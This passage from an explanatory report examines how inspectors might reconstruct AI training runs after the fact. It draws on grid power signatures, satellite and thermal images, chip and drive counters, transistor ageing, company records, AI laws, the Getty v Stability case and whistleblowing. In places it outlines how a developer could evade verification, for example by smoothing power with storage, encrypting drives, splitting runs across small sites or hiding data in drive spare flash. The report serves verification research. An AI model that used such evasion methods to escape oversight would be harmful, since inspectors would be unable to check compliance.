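Krajacic and colleagues model the swing as a square wave, which switches between a high and a low level. They break it down into smooth oscillations at the basic frequency and its multiples. The size of each oscillation is:

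A = (4P ÷ hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

Here P is half the difference between the high and low levels, D is the fraction of each cycle spent at the high level, and h is 1 for the basic frequency, 2 for twice that frequency, and so on. Take a 100 MW site that drops to 50 MW for half of every second. P is 25 MW and D is 0.5, so the formula gives an oscillation of about 32 MW at one cycle per second, none at two and about 11 MW at three. An uneven cycle would add an oscillation at two. With a fast enough recording, an analyst could work out the length of the cycle and the share of it that the chips spent calculating. The analyst could not work out the size of the model from this, because a larger model on more chips can have the same rhythm. A meter that reports every 15 minutes would show only a steady 75 MW.

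Grid operators do have suitable instruments. Phasor measurement units, which track voltage and current at points across a network, typically report 30 to 60 times a second. It is much less certain that anyone would still have the readings months later. Krajacic and colleagues reproduce three real traces of data-centre demand, so some recordings exist, but they note that researchers have often used idealised square waves because they lacked real data. Operators have most reason to save readings when something goes wrong, and nobody has a reason to save them from a run that causes no trouble. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists recent disturbances, including two in the same part of Northern Virginia in which customers' protection equipment responded together and cut demand on the grid by a gigawatt or more.

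The swings can also travel. Every grid has natural frequencies at which its generators sway against one another, and a load that pulses near one of these frequencies can set off a much wider oscillation. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) warns that such oscillations could become severe on grids where data centres make up a very large share of demand. They are the nearest electrical equivalent to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. Instruments far from the site could detect them, and some grids cross borders. Engineers already have methods for tracing an oscillation to its source, although two data centres that pulse at the same frequency can strengthen or partly cancel each other's effect.

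But an oscillation isn't proof of training, because arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators caused similar problems decades ago. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes the synchronised changes that AI training produces within milliseconds as unlike those of traditional industry, so a very fast recording made close to the site would probably make it easier to tell training from other sources than a slower one made far away.

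Even specialists with access to a data centre's power readings might struggle to tell what its chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to evade detection. They think it may become feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to learn from. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose trusted power sensors inside data centres, and list predicting the power signature of a given AI workload as an unsolved problem.

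A developer can also remove the rhythm from its power demand before it reaches the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes energy storage at the grid connection that charges and discharges to even out the demand. A developer could install it solely to protect the grid, which is its intended purpose. The meter would still record the total energy used, but it would no longer show the rhythm, which is the best sign of training.

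### Satellite archives

An archived satellite image can show what a site was capable of on the day it was taken. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate power from such images. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these figures into cooling capacity, which the analysts use to calculate how much power the computers could use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

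The method is usually less exact. Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Its analysts first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

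All this evidence is about capacity, and a site with plenty of cooling may be idle. Ordinary satellite images occasionally show that equipment was running. Epoch AI judged one building at the Hohhot site to be operational in an image from 18 August 2026, partly because some of its cooling fans had coloured smears. Many satellites capture each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each colour.

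Thermal images are better suited to this. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It says the image shows which chillers and transformers were active. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts the mine's consumption at 700 MW, more than most AI data centres use. Nothing in SatVu's description of the heat would distinguish the mine from an AI data centre.

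Another problem is that a high-resolution thermal image exists only if someone pointed a satellite at the site. Public satellites photograph everything, but less sharply and at fixed intervals. HAQAST (2025) describes researchers testing Landsat 8 thermal data on a data centre in Atlanta. Landsat 8 passes over a given place every 16 days, so it would have five or six chances to observe a 90-day run, or fewer if clouds blocked the view.

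The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary images are generally better for following construction than operations, because little changes outside a finished building. For example, the company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite imagery suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. An inspector could use such images years later to rule out a training run that a building could not have supported at the time.

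### Reconstructing the early months of Colossus 1

Outsiders can combine such records to trace how Colossus 1 was powered in 2024. Pallone (2026), a letter from a US congressman to Musk, states that the site had at least 16 gas turbines, with a capacity of 105 MW, by 12 June 2024. According to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*, the site began operating that July with an 8 MW grid connection, which grew to 150 MW in November. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* confirms that turbines powered the first group of chips until the larger connection was ready.

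For its first few months, the site could draw up to about 113 MW, of which the grid could supply only 7 percent. An inspector who relied on the utility's meter would have missed almost all of the site's power use. Aerial photographs provided some of the missing information. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that a commissioned flight photographed the site on 31 March 2025 and revealed 35 turbines, though xAI had permits for only 15. Epoch AI later estimated from the cooling equipment that total demand was 200 to 500 MW, consistent with the 300 MW that xAI had requested from the utility.

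A thermal camera can show that turbines are running, which counting them cannot. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* presents drone footage from late January 2026 of xAI's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which exists only to power a data centre. The footage shows turbines operating without a permit, and its date makes it evidence of a violation, because a federal ruling had reiterated nearly two weeks earlier that the turbines needed one.

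None of these records shows which model the chips were working on. Data Center Dynamics reports that xAI used Colossus to both train and run its chatbot Grok, and neither the turbines nor the cooling equipment shows how much power went to each. In May 2026 another developer, Anthropic, agreed to take over all of the site's computing capacity. That change of user wouldn't necessarily be visible from above. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes can't establish who uses it.

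### Can archives make up for the missing residue?

Archived satellite images have some advantages over xenon. They do not decay, the developer cannot delete them from someone else's archive, and an outside party records their date. If a developer declared a site idle during a pause, a single thermal image of busy chillers would contradict the declaration. The developer could still answer that the chips were doing permitted work, and the image could not disprove that. The images are therefore comparable to seismic records, which can show that an explosion happened but not, as xenon can, that it was nuclear. Baker, Kulp and colleagues accordingly treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods of verification.

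The records also work best for large sites, which a developer hiding a training run may avoid. Scher and Thiergart warn that a covert run could be spread over several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that training across scattered sites will become almost as efficient as training in one place. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, each 5,000-chip site would need only about 6 MW. A site that small could fit inside an existing commercial building, and an analyst would have no reason to look for it there in the archive.

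## What do the chips, memory and storage retain?

An inspector who gets inside a data centre can examine the machines themselves. Their working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, while their drives keep data until something overwrites or erases it. The chips store a few counters that can last as long as the chips do, and years of use also slowly change the transistors.

### Working memory

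During training, a chip's working memory holds its share of the model's weights, the corrections it is about to make to them, and running averages of past corrections. A chip that only answers users' requests needs the weights but not the corrections or their averages. A copy of the memory made during the run would therefore be strong evidence of training.

Almost nothing in working memory outlasts the run. Working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which the hardware has to refresh many times a second. A certificate NVIDIA publishes for its Jetson Thor, a small computer module rather than a data-centre chip, lists turning off the power as the only step for clearing the 128 GB of working memory. The module's boot software is in a separate flash chip, which keeps its contents without power and has to be cleared with erase commands.

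The charge in working memory fades over seconds or minutes, and more slowly if the chip is cold. Investigators who seize a running machine can sometimes use this delay to recover data, but it doesn't help them weeks later, and by then the next job will usually have overwritten the memory.

### Deleted checkpoints on drives

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. To resume training after a failure, the developer must also save the running averages, so a full checkpoint may take up 10 TB or more. The developer usually deletes most checkpoints to free up space.

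Deleting a file often removes only the entry the computer uses to find it. On a magnetic disk, the data remains until new data overwrites it. Solid-state drives use flash memory, which cannot overwrite data directly, so the drive writes new data elsewhere and erases the old block later, at a time determined by its firmware. In *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, Buddhanoy (2026) treats permanently removing data from modern flash chips as a distinct security challenge.

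A recovered fragment could be valuable, depending on what it contains. A piece of the final weights shows only that the site stored the model, which it might have downloaded to serve users. Running averages, or pieces of several successive checkpoints, point to training because nobody needs them to run a finished model.

This evidence is easy to destroy. A developer that encrypts its drives from the start can make everything on them unreadable in seconds by deleting the key. It can also overwrite or shred the drives. Deleted checkpoints are therefore most likely to incriminate a developer that was careless or did not expect an inspection.

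### Proving that nothing remains

Destroying data is much easier than proving it is gone. Inspectors might want such proof after a developer agrees to give up a forbidden model, or during routine checks that machines hold no undeclared work.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has tested one way to check a machine's memory for hidden data. According to *Memory Wipes*, Amodo's own account of the work, written by samdorey, the inspector sends a starting value, and the developer's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations, with a time limit so short that the machine must already have them stored. A machine that had kept space for hidden data would be missing some of the numbers.

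The machine must not be able to recalculate a missing number in time, so each one depends on others before it:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the number for location n, and p₁ to pₖ are the earlier locations it depends on. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short digital fingerprint. Amodo assumes a time limit of one millisecond. The processor in its test server could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within the limit. The team therefore arranged the numbers so that recovering a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

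This protection takes a lot of computation, because most of the hashes serve only to make the stored numbers hard to recalculate. Filling 130 GiB of memory as a single block means computing 9.1 trillion hashes to store 4.4 billion numbers, which would take the processor about 61 hours. Amodo cut the time by dividing the memory into much smaller blocks.

The team tried the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and erased more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory along with an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. It used those speeds to estimate that wiping one compute tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes, not counting the drives.

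Drives take far longer to fill. Amodo's 1 TB test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB per second, so filling it took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. The widely repeated 24-hour figure is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives in parallel might reduce it.

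Some memory cannot be wiped because it holds the operating system and drivers that the machine needs to perform the wipe. Amodo expects to get this below 1 GiB, about 0.05 percent of the space that a trillion weights would need. A large model would not fit in that space, but training code or encryption keys would. The figure appears to exclude the spare flash inside each drive, which the computer cannot normally address. A developer that could rewrite a drive's firmware might hide data there. An online claim that the test left more than 100 TB of a rack unwiped seems to come from adding up this spare flash across every drive. Nobody measured that total, because Amodo did not wipe a full rack.

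The machines also have to be wiped at the same time, because a developer could otherwise move data from one to another before the wipe. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to clear it.

### Wear counters on drives

Solid-state drives record their own use. Under NVMe, the standard most data-centre drives follow, a drive reports how much data it has written, how many hours it has been on and roughly what percentage of its rated life it has used. These figures survive a restart, and deleting files does not change them.

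If a developer saved a 10 TB checkpoint every hour for 90 days and spread the data evenly over 2,000 drives, it would write 21,600 TB in total, or 10.8 TB per drive. A 15 TB drive rated for one full rewrite a day for five years can take about 27,000 TB of writes, so the run would use only 0.04 percent of its rated life. The drive's reported wear percentage would probably not change, but its count of data written would rise by 10.8 TB.

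That count could help distinguish training from serving users, which mostly involves reading weights. But some serving systems also write a lot, such as when they save intermediate results from long conversations. The drive doesn't record what it wrote or which job the data came from, and a developer could send its checkpoints to drives in another building.

### Error records on chips

Nvidia's data-centre chips check their memory for errors and record the results. According to the manual for Nvidia's monitoring tool, volatile error counts reset when the driver reloads, while aggregate counts persist indefinitely. The chips also have a small permanent store, the InfoROM, for configuration and status data.

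| Record | Survives a restart? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile error counts | No | Memory errors since the driver last loaded |
| Aggregate error counts | Yes | Memory errors over the chip's life |
| Memory repairs | Yes | Faulty rows of memory that the chip has replaced with spare ones |
| Time Run | Yes | Total time that the driver has been running |
| Power-smoothing wear | Presumably, as it measures remaining life | Wear on circuits that even out power use |

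Memory repairs last longest. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* explains that a chip can replace up to 512 rows of faulty memory and that the changes remain for the rest of its life. NVIDIA lists the feature for the generation that includes the H100. Older chips had no spare rows and instead stopped using up to 64 faulty sections of memory. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* explains that these chips stored the addresses of the faulty sections in the InfoROM so that the driver could avoid them after each restart.

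An inspector could read the repair records without going through the developer's operating system. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* describes a separate management connection that reports how many rows have been replaced and how many spares are left. The inspector would still have to trust the chip's firmware.

None of these records shows what a chip was computing. A memory fault can occur during training, serving or a climate simulation, and two identical chips may develop very different numbers of faults by chance. Time Run is more useful because a developer would struggle to explain thousands of hours on a chip it had declared unused. But the driver can be running while the chip is idle, so Time Run doesn't measure how many FLOP the chip performed.

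The wear gauge for power smoothing is the most suggestive of training. Power smoothing can reduce the power swings of training, but using it wears down the circuits. A developer that used it to hide the rhythm of its training from the grid would therefore leave evidence on its chips, though it could avoid this by smoothing its demand with separate energy storage. Heavy wear would not prove that training took place, because the feature can also be on during other work.

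The counters are also open to tampering and error. Nvidia's tool lets an administrator reset the aggregate error counts. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a fault that made a lifetime count read 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold. A driver update fixed the fault. That value is obviously wrong, but an inspector might not notice a smaller error.

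### How use ages a chip

Transistors are tiny switches that turn on at a certain voltage, known as the threshold. Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems*, explain that voltage and heat gradually trap electric charge in and around a transistor's insulating layer. This raises the threshold, so the transistor switches more slowly. In the most common model, the damage grows with time as follows:

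shift in threshold = A × tⁿ

Here t is the time under stress, n is usually 1/4, and A depends on the transistor, its voltage and its temperature. Some of the shift reverses when the voltage is removed, but researchers disagree about whether all of it can. Fast-moving electrons also damage the transistor as it switches, and this damage does not reverse when the voltage is removed.

A ring oscillator can measure the slowdown. It is a loop of simple circuits in which a signal keeps flipping between 0 and 1, and the flipping slows as the transistors age. Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*, describe a design with two loops on one chip, one always on and the other rarely used. A difference in their speeds suggests the chip has been used. The test isn't very accurate, because small manufacturing differences also make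 one loop faster than the other.

Ageing slows a chip only slightly. Vakil and colleagues note that designers typically allow for a 5 to 10 percent loss of speed, enough to keep a chip working for five to seven years on average. Their method needs no special sensor. It looks for a difference between the signal paths that should age most and those that should age least. They developed it using simulated ageing.

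Memory cells offer another measure of how much a chip has been used. A cell of static memory, or SRAM, has two halves, and whichever switches first when the power comes on determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. Storing a 0 for a long time wears the cell so that it is more likely to start as 1, and storing a 1 has the opposite effect. Software tends to store more 0s than 1s, so a used chip tends to start with more 1s than a new chip.

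### Tests on used chips

Most of this research aims to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, ran five typical programs on small Texas Instruments microcontrollers, raising the voltage and temperature to speed up ageing. Their test correctly classified chips with the equivalent of five months' use 72.9 percent of the time, and chips with the equivalent of five years' use 84.1 percent. Accounting for which software the chip might have run raised these figures to 82.8 and 92.0 percent.

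They also aged six chips by the equivalent of five years, three filled with 0s and three with 1s. In the chips filled with 0s, the share of cells that started as 1 every time rose by 8.6 percentage points. Ordinary software has a weaker effect because it changes the stored values. Most of the measurable change came in the first three or four months of use.

In *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) studied chips that had aged naturally. They used 154 microcontroller boards from a shared research facility in France, each used for two to 18 months. They recorded the starting pattern of each board's memory 1,000 times, trained machine-learning models on 107 boards and tested them on the other 47.

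The best model estimated the time in use with an average error of about 24 percent. Its R² score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every board. The best models for sorting boards into six-month bands scored about 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false matches. The true usage times were uncertain because the researchers knew how long users had booked each board but not how heavily they had used it.

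The same study hints that ageing can sometimes reveal more than total use. Seven other microcontrollers had run a single program for two years at a particle accelerator in Germany. On one of them, the researchers could see which part of the memory the program had used. They could not see this on the French board they examined, probably because its users had run many different programs.

These studies tested microcontrollers or simulated circuits, not AI accelerators. The 2024 review covers microcontrollers, other embedded chips and their power supplies. The same physics applies to the transistors in modern accelerators, but an inspector would need chips with known histories to calibrate a test. The inspector would also have to read the memory before start-up software overwrote it, which might require the manufacturer's help.

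### Two chips after 90 days

Consider two new, identical accelerators that run for 90 days at the same voltage, temperature and level of activity. One trains a model and the other serves users. If one day of use shifts the threshold by one unit, the formula gives the same result for both:

90^(1/4) ≈ 3.1 units

An inspector who measured only this shift could tell that both chips had been busy but not which one had trained the model. In practice, training and serving use the arithmetic circuits and memory connections in different proportions, so some parts of the chip might age faster under one than the other. A test based on that difference would need many reference chips, and a developer could obscure the pattern by giving each chip a mixture of work. The stored data is also unlikely to leave an imprint, because the numbers in an accelerator's SRAM change constantly during both training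 and serving.

The shift doesn't show when the work took place either, because ninety days of work in spring and ninety in autumn have nearly the same effect. One type of damage partly fades after use and another does not, so comparing the two might eventually help date the work, much as comparing two xenon isotopes that decay at different rates helps date a nuclear test. But this fading, unlike radioactive decay, depends on temperature and may never be complete.

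Earlier use makes a run still harder to detect. If the training chip had already worked for 275 days, the 90-day run would raise its shift from 4.07 units to 4.37. That increase of 0.30 units is about a tenth of the run's effect on a new chip. The formula also magnifies measurement errors. An inspector who measured the shift 5 percent too high would overestimate the time in use by about 22 percent. On a chip with a year of use, that is nearly 80 days, almost as long as the run.

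If the errors in measuring different chips were independent, the average for 100 chips would be ten times as accurate as a single measurement. But an error that affected all the chips, such as a wrong assumption about their temperature, would not average out. The test would be most useful where the developer had declared the chips new or unused, since even a rough measurement could contradict that.

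### Reactor graphite

Nuclear scientists use a similar method to estimate how much plutonium some reactors have produced in their lifetimes. These reactors contain graphite blocks, which slow down neutrons. The graphite includes traces of boron, and one form of it, boron-10, absorbs neutrons much more readily than the other, boron-11, so the proportion of boron-10 falls while the reactor runs. Scientists measure such ratios in samples from the core to calculate how many neutrons passed through it, then use a model of the reactor to convert that number into an estimate of plutonium. For reactors that have run for a long time, they use elements such as titanium instead, because the boron-10 runs out.

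Like chip ageing, the isotope ratios in a reactor's graphite indicate a total but not how it built up over time. A reactor that produced plutonium steadily for ten years could leave the same ratios as one that produced the same amount in several short campaigns. Inspectors could not tell from the ratios when the plutonium was made or which of it went into weapons.

But the total is much more useful in the nuclear case. Inspectors want to know how much plutonium a state may possess, and they can compare the estimate with what it has declared. A cap on AI training applies to each run, so a lifetime total for the chips gives only an upper limit on the size of any one run. Ten permitted runs could age the chips as much as one forbidden run ten times the size.

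The changes in a reactor's graphite are also more closely tied to plutonium production than a chip's wear is to computation. The neutrons that change the graphite come from the same chain reaction that makes the plutonium, and each isotope absorbs them at a known rate. A transistor's aging depends on its voltage, temperature and pattern of use, and constant stress can wear it more than intermittent stress. Two chips that have performed the same number of FLOP may therefore have aged differently.

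A developer can also remove its chips far more easily than a state can remove a reactor core, which may contain more than a thousand tonnes of radioactive graphite. After a forbidden run, the developer could sell the chips, spread them across other data centres or scrap them. Measuring the chips' age would then help an inspector only if the inspector knew which chips had been in the building.

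## What do company files, suppliers and staff preserve?

A supplier's sales records may show which chips went into a data centre, even after the developer has moved or scrapped the chips. A large training run produces many other records, because engineers need them to keep the run going and accountants need them to pay for it.

### Records of an ordinary run

| Record | Date | Scale | Place | Purpose | Who else may hold a copy |
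|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job schedules | Start and end of each job | Chips used and for how long | Names of machines | Little beyond the job's name | Cloud provider, if the chips are rented |
| Performance logs | Time of each update | Data processed and speed | Rarely | Strong evidence of training | A company that hosts logs |
| Checkpoints | Time of each save | Size of the model | No | Strong, if there is a series | Cloud storage provider |
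| Code history | Time of each change | Planned settings | No | What the developer meant to train | Code-hosting company, staff laptops |
| Fault reports | Time of each failure | A rough idea of the number of machines | Often | Sometimes | Makers of the chips and servers |
| Cloud invoices | Billing period | Hours of chip use | Often the region | No | Cloud provider, auditors |
| Chip orders | Delivery date | Number and type of chips | Delivery address | No | Manufacturer, dealer, customs |

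The records most likely to exist outside the company are good evidence of when and where a training run took place and how large it was. The best evidence of its purpose is in the performance logs and the code, which the company can keep entirely on its own machines.

A performance log can also reveal the total FLOP. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out the corrections, so:

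total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Fault reports accumulate quickly in a big run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. Many such failures lead to repairs or replacements, which can leave a second set of records with the supplier.

Financial records often outlast technical ones. British companies must generally keep their accounts for six years. Amazon's cloud service shows customers their account activity for only the past 90 days unless they arrange to save it for longer. An inspector who arrives a year after a training run may therefore find the bill for a cluster of chips but no record of what ran on it.

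### Meta's log of OPT-175B

In 2022 Meta published its engineers' log for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. The engineers took turns watching the run and left dated notes on what had gone wrong. According to Meta's paper on the model, the run used 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and reduced the size of the updates to the weights.

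These details allow two separate estimates of the run's size. Meta planned to train on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported that each chip ran at up to 1.47 × 10^14 operations per second and that the run took the equivalent of about 33 days of continuous training. Multiplying those figures by the number of chips gives 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The second estimate is a third higher because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

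An outsider who knew only that the chips had been in use for two months and assumed they ran the whole time would have overestimated the total by about 80 percent.

Anyone who forged such a log would have to make the restarts match the job schedule, the failures match the supplier's repairs and the total match the finished model. That would be laborious but possible, so an inspector would need other techniques to prove that a log was true. Meta published its log voluntarily and had little reason to falsify it.

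### What developers must document by law

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed documentation requirements. Since August 2025, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under an annex to the Act, this must include the training methods, the origin and amount of the data, the computing resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The computers' location is not required. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

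Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, or after they learn that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets no retention period for the developer's own copy of the technical documentation. But a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who has to keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

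| Rules | What they cover | Retention | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training methods, data, computing, time and energy | Ten years for EU representatives and signatories of the code | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Content used for training | No period in the Act | Anyone |
| California AB 2013 | Sources and size of datasets, and when the developer first used them | No period in the law | Anyone |
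| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Five years for information cut from the published versions | Anyone can read the published versions; a state office receives incident reports |
| US export regulations | Sales of controlled chips abroad | Five years | US Commerce Department |

Both Californian laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 helps date a run because it requires the developer to publish when it first used each dataset. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it requires little information about the training run. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

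Most of these duties apply only when a developer releases a model, but SB 53 also requires the largest developers to submit summaries to California of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU Act excludes AI that serves only military, defence or national-security purposes. A state secretly breaking an international cap would therefore fall outside the rules, and it would also have little reason to document the run for foreigners. For models that the rules do cover, an inspector can treat the documents as a declaration and compare them with other evidence.

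### Getty Images v Stability AI

A copyright case in London tested whether a company's files could show where training had taken place. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. British copyright law covers only copying in the UK, so this part of the claim depended on where the copying had happened.

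At first, Getty had little more evidence than that some of Stability's developers lived in the UK, and it asked the court to infer that they had downloaded images there. Stability tried to have the claim dismissed without a trial, but the judge, Joanna Smith, refused in late 2023. Milbank, a law firm, notes that she still saw strong support in the evidence for Stability's position that no training had taken place in the UK.

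Stability later disclosed about 9,000 documents, running to 78,000 pages. *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), a ruling of 1 May 2025, describes how Getty's lawyers used them to try to work out which datasets from LAION, a German organisation, had trained which version of Stable Diffusion. One of Stability's witnesses knew that LAION datasets had been used, but he could not identify which versions each had trained.

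They also came across two datasets that nobody had mentioned in the case before. Stability's lawyers had searched its files for "LAION" but not for the names of any other datasets, so the search may have missed more about these two. The judge largely prevented Getty from relying on the two datasets because it had raised them only weeks before the trial.

By then Getty had conceded that the final training did not take place in the UK. It argued instead that a team based mostly in Britain had probably downloaded images to their own computers to test filters for the training data. The judge pointed out that no document from the time mentioned the test datasets Getty described, and two members of the team denied downloading any such images.

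Getty also accused Stability of failing to keep and disclose proper records. The judge did not allow this allegation into the case because Getty had not specified what was missing.

Getty abandoned the claim about training shortly before closing arguments. The final judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), records that Getty acknowledged having no evidence of training or development in the UK. It also states that Stability gave the model's researchers access to rented Amazon computers located outside the UK. Stability had not asked the court to declare where training took place, so the judge made no finding on it.

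Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, a legal commentary, attributes Getty's difficulty partly to Stability's limited record-keeping and partly to Getty's failure to follow up new leads in time. According to the commentary, the decisive evidence was testimony from Stability's staff that all the work took place on foreign cloud servers and that nobody had needed to download the datasets to Britain.

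The case shows how much an investigator can depend on the other side's searches and witnesses, even with a court's power to demand documents. It doesn't show that a developer successfully hid anything. The files may have contained no proof of copying in Britain because no copying took place there.

Stability named the training data in its public descriptions of the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, but in those of a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, it no longer explained how it had trained the model.

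Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India's Copyright Law* (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court applied Indian law to OpenAI's training in an interim order of July 2026, even though the servers were abroad, because someone had accessed the material from within India. OpenAI has appealed.

### Nvidia's records on DeepSeek

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of a US congressional committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. According to the letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the evidence came from documents about the relationship that Nvidia supplied at the committee's request. The committee could get these records even though DeepSeek was beyond its reach, because DeepSeek's supplier was an American company.

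According to the letter, Nvidia's records show that its staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, according to an internal Nvidia report.

Both the phrase and the figure had already appeared in DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024. Nvidia may have repeated them from there, in which case its files do not independently confirm the size of the run. The letter quotes only fragments, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia measured anything itself. Nvidia's work with DeepSeek on training is more valuable as evidence, because the staff involved may know how the run was organised.

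Even an accurate count of chip hours does not determine the total FLOP. If every H800 had run constantly at the speed Shavit gives for the similar H100, the total would have been about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that the model used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third as much.

The records also show that a supplier may know little about a customer's purpose. Moolenaar accepts that DeepSeek appeared to be a civilian laboratory when Nvidia helped it, and that no public record identified it as a military contractor. He argues that its models have since entered Chinese military systems.

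### What staff can add

People can explain what a document leaves out, such as what a job called "test-7" was for. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification that states could use to check each other's compliance with AI rules. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that depend on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, whereas the technical layers still need much research.

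A whistleblower programme would give staff a protected, confidential way to report violations, and a reason to use it. Its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose n people know, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it within a year. Then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a run independently has a 1 percent chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent with 20 people and 87 percent with 200. A developer can reduce this chance by telling fewer people. Meta's paper on OPT-175B had only 19 authors, though other people would have known that the chips were busy. The developer could also tell most of its engineers that a forbidden run was permitted.

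The formula may overstate how reliable whistleblowing is, because people's decisions are not independent. If a government threatens everyone on a project, they may all keep quiet. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but consider it unclear how well such programmes work.

Some whistleblowers already have legal protection. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents and who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. An engineer whose own government had ordered a secret run could not count on either protection.

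Without waiting for anyone to come forward, an inspector could question engineers, technicians and managers separately and compare their answers with one another and with the job schedules. Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies could reveal a violation, and that better lie detection might help one day, although governments could abuse it. Interviews fail if staff can lie without being caught.

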